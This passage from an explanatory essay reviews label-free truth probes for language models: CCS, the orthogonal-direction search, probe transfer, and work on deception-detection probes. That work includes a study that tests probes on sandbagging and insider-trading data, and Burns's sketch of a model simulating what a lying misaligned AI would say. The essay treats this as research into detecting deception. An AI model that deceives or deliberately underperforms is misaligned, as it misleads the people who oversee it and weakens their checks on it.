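This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on those questions. In Ying and colleagues' data it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In the example with twenty noisy entries, two probes that copy different entries have a cosine similarity of 0, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.66. Because Σ depends on the questions, two probes can be nearly equivalent on one dataset and unrelated on another.

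Computing Σ takes no labels, so someone with twenty candidate probes can measure how often they agree on questions nobody can answer. If the probes all agree, they are effectively one candidate for those questions, though it may still be the wrong one. If they disagree, Burns's equivalence fails on the questions where it matters. Roger's post does not include this test, which would need only activations for some hard questions.

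Burns hoped to identify the model's own beliefs without labels, as the feature that stays confident where "what a human would say" is close to 50/50. He also considered a harder case, in which the model represents what a misaligned AI would say. This feature would differ from the model's beliefs exactly when the imagined AI lies. Burns reasoned that if the model has to represent those lies to simulate them, they should be easier to predict from the representations behind the misaligned answers than from those behind the beliefs. He presented this as a rough sketch and reported no experiment on it.

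The 50/50 test depends on probes being less confident when the answer is undetermined. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that label-free methods often aren't. They tested the methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a mixture of solutions to school mathematics problems and political claims that have no factual answer. The methods were often at least as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics, and in some cases had only learned to distinguish mathematics from politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and a political opinion differs from a factual question beyond human ability. But the result makes it risky to infer from a probe's confidence whose view it represents.

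*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers more encouraging evidence from models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in middle layers, usually still recovered what the model had learned, regardless of what it wrote. Such probes can also carry over to problems harder than those in their training data, the kind of transfer Burns needs. However, the experiment had correct answers to check the probes against, which a real application would lack.

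### Twenty dimensions instead of 1,024

If the 20 directions in Roger's result contain most of what a probe needs, we can search those 20 dimensions instead of all 1,024, which takes far fewer labels.

Searching fewer dimensions makes a probe less likely to fit the labels by chance. If the labels were random, a probe restricted to 20 dimensions could still fit all of them about half the time with 40 questions, but only about one time in 200 with 60. A probe using all 1,024 dimensions would almost always fit 60 random labels perfectly, so its success on the labelled questions would not show that it detects truth.

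The gain in accuracy can also be large. Suppose that the information about truth lies entirely within the 20 dimensions, that the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, and that the best possible probe reaches 97.7%. A probe that estimates the mean-difference direction from n labelled statements in d dimensions has an accuracy of about

Φ(4 / √(4 + d/n))

With 40 labels, this is 97% in 20 dimensions and 77% in 1,024. It depends only on the ratio of dimensions to labels, so a search over all 1,024 dimensions would need 2,048 labels to reach 97%.

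Roger's directions don't fully satisfy the first assumption. Accuracy had barely fallen by round 20, so a lot of information about truth probably lies outside the space that the twenty directions span. Keeping only those directions would lose some of that information, whereas removing the mean difference took out all the linearly readable information in one step. It is an open question whether a supervised probe limited to the twenty directions would match one with access to the whole activation, but this would be easy to test.

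*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Yoo and Skapars (2026), tested the more general idea that choosing the right few dimensions helps a probe work on new kinds of data. They trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to recognise deception in role-playing scenarios, then evaluated them on two insider-trading datasets and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They built a subset of the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations by repeatedly adding the component that most improved performance on the test domain. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough. The probe's weights came only from the role-playing data, but the choice of components used labels from the test domain.

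Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without those labels. For each one, a language model described what the most and least strongly activating examples had in common, and rated how well the contrast was likely to apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components with the highest rating.

| Test data | AUROC with the whole activation | AUROC with components chosen using test labels | AUROC with components chosen by the language model |
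|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (reports) | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

On the other insider-trading dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Choosing components by their variance, or by how heavily the role-playing probe weighted them, didn't close the gap on the two harder tests. So directions that look equally good on the training data can differ greatly in how well they transfer.

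The experiment also shows that a bit count is a poor measure of how hard a search is. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 components out of 100, so singling out one subset takes 55 bits, compared with Roger's 20. Yet a step-by-step search finds a good subset after trying about 1,400 probes, presumably because many subsets are good enough. The need for labels from the test domain was harder to meet, since the language model's ratings recovered 78% of the possible gain on one dataset and only 25% on the other. The study covers one layer of one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not check whether the model uses the components they selected.

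Another option is to combine several candidates, in the hope that at least one tracks truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the full paper behind Canavan and colleagues' post, tested this with weighted sums of random probes or of principal components. In one test, political statements had separate, unrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the prompt specified which label the probe should predict. Most methods found political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. An ensemble of principal components avoided this, but ensembles did not solve the same kind of problem on a dataset of online comments, where toxicity was the most prominent feature. The paper did not test directions from Roger's recursive search.

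### Candidates that the orthogonal count leaves out

Roger's count covers directions that were accurate on datasets where truth was easy to read. The CCS loss allows far more. Besides proving that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach zero loss, Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any CCS probe and any other way of answering the questions, a second probe gives those answers with the same loss. The second probe keeps the first probe's p⁺ and p⁻ where the first probe's answer already matches, and replaces them with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ where it doesn't. The replacement reverses the answer but changes only the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so the consistency loss stays the same. The confidence loss also stays the same in the symmetrical version that Farquhar and colleagues use.

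With 300 training questions, as in COPA, there are 2³⁰⁰ ways to answer, and the loss alone provides none of the 300 bits needed to pick one. Like the first proof, this one shows only that such probes exist. But it means that if a search finds truth, the reason must be in the model, the prompts or the training procedure, because the loss can be equally low for any set of answers.

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that training sometimes finds a feature other than the intended one. In their simplest experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on them. The label-free methods then classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. The principal component separated the prompts by the added word, as did many CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy. Which feature CCS found depended on its random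 starting weights.

A more realistic version added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", chosen at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like the confusion between beliefs that worried Burns, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature could instead be whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the contrast pair. That would require no representation of anyone's beliefs.

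In a third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion on the question at hand, through examples in which she answered correctly except when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while nearly all were right on other topics. The principal component was usually right on both. This is the most worrying of the three results because the opinion was never stated, but it also has the weakest support. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not replicate it on three other models, where ordinary CCS stayed accurate.

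Laurito and his co-authors replicated the experiment with random words and found a partial remedy. Their method groups similar contrast pairs by the average of their two activations, then normalises each group separately, which removes many differences unrelated to the answer. With Mistral 7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a supervised probe. But they acknowledge that the method can't separate a model's own knowledge from its simulation of someone else's.

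These experiments matter for the size of the candidate set because a direction that tracked Alice's opinion would score about 50% on truth, and would look like a failed round in Roger's accuracy curve. A researcher without labels could not distinguish it from a successful one. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt Burns's assumption that such features are few. They argue that predicting internet text calls for features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, though neither they nor Burns have counted these features.

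Burns's own proposal, to look for features that are uncorrelated with those already found, has the opposite weakness. Suppose that "what a human would say" and the model's beliefs agree on 95% of a balanced set of questions. Their correlation on those questions is 0.9, so once the search has found one of them, requiring zero correlation rules out the other. Roger's orthogonality constraint would allow both. Burns's search would work only on questions where the two features often differ, mainly those that people can't answer.

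Both kinds of search also assume that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on sixteen models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some were about invented things, such as a city called Staakess, so the models could not have any information about them. They trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else, another for false statements, and a third for statements that were neither. If truth and falsehood were exact opposites, the first two directions would have a cosine similarity of −1, and their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they span, would be 1. The effective rank was 1.93 for their method and 1.73 for an ordinary classifier.

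Part of this difference comes from the design. A probe that separates true statements from both false and invented ones has a different task from a reversed falsehood probe, so its direction would differ even if true and false statements lay along one line and invented ones lay off it. Noise in the fitted directions also keeps them from being exact opposites. The stronger evidence is that probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified invented ones as true or false, even with a statistical procedure that allowed them to abstain. CCS probably has the same problem. If a probe rejected both "yes" and "no" for a question about Staakess, its consistency loss would be 1, the maximum, although rejecting both might be the most accurate description of what the model represents.

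Finally, any candidate set depends on the layer and prompt used to search for it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual statements and in later layers for reasoning tasks. A simple instruction to judge correctness also changed the directions and how well they transferred. Roger's twenty directions come from one layer and one style of prompt, so a search at another layer could return probes that disagree with all of them.
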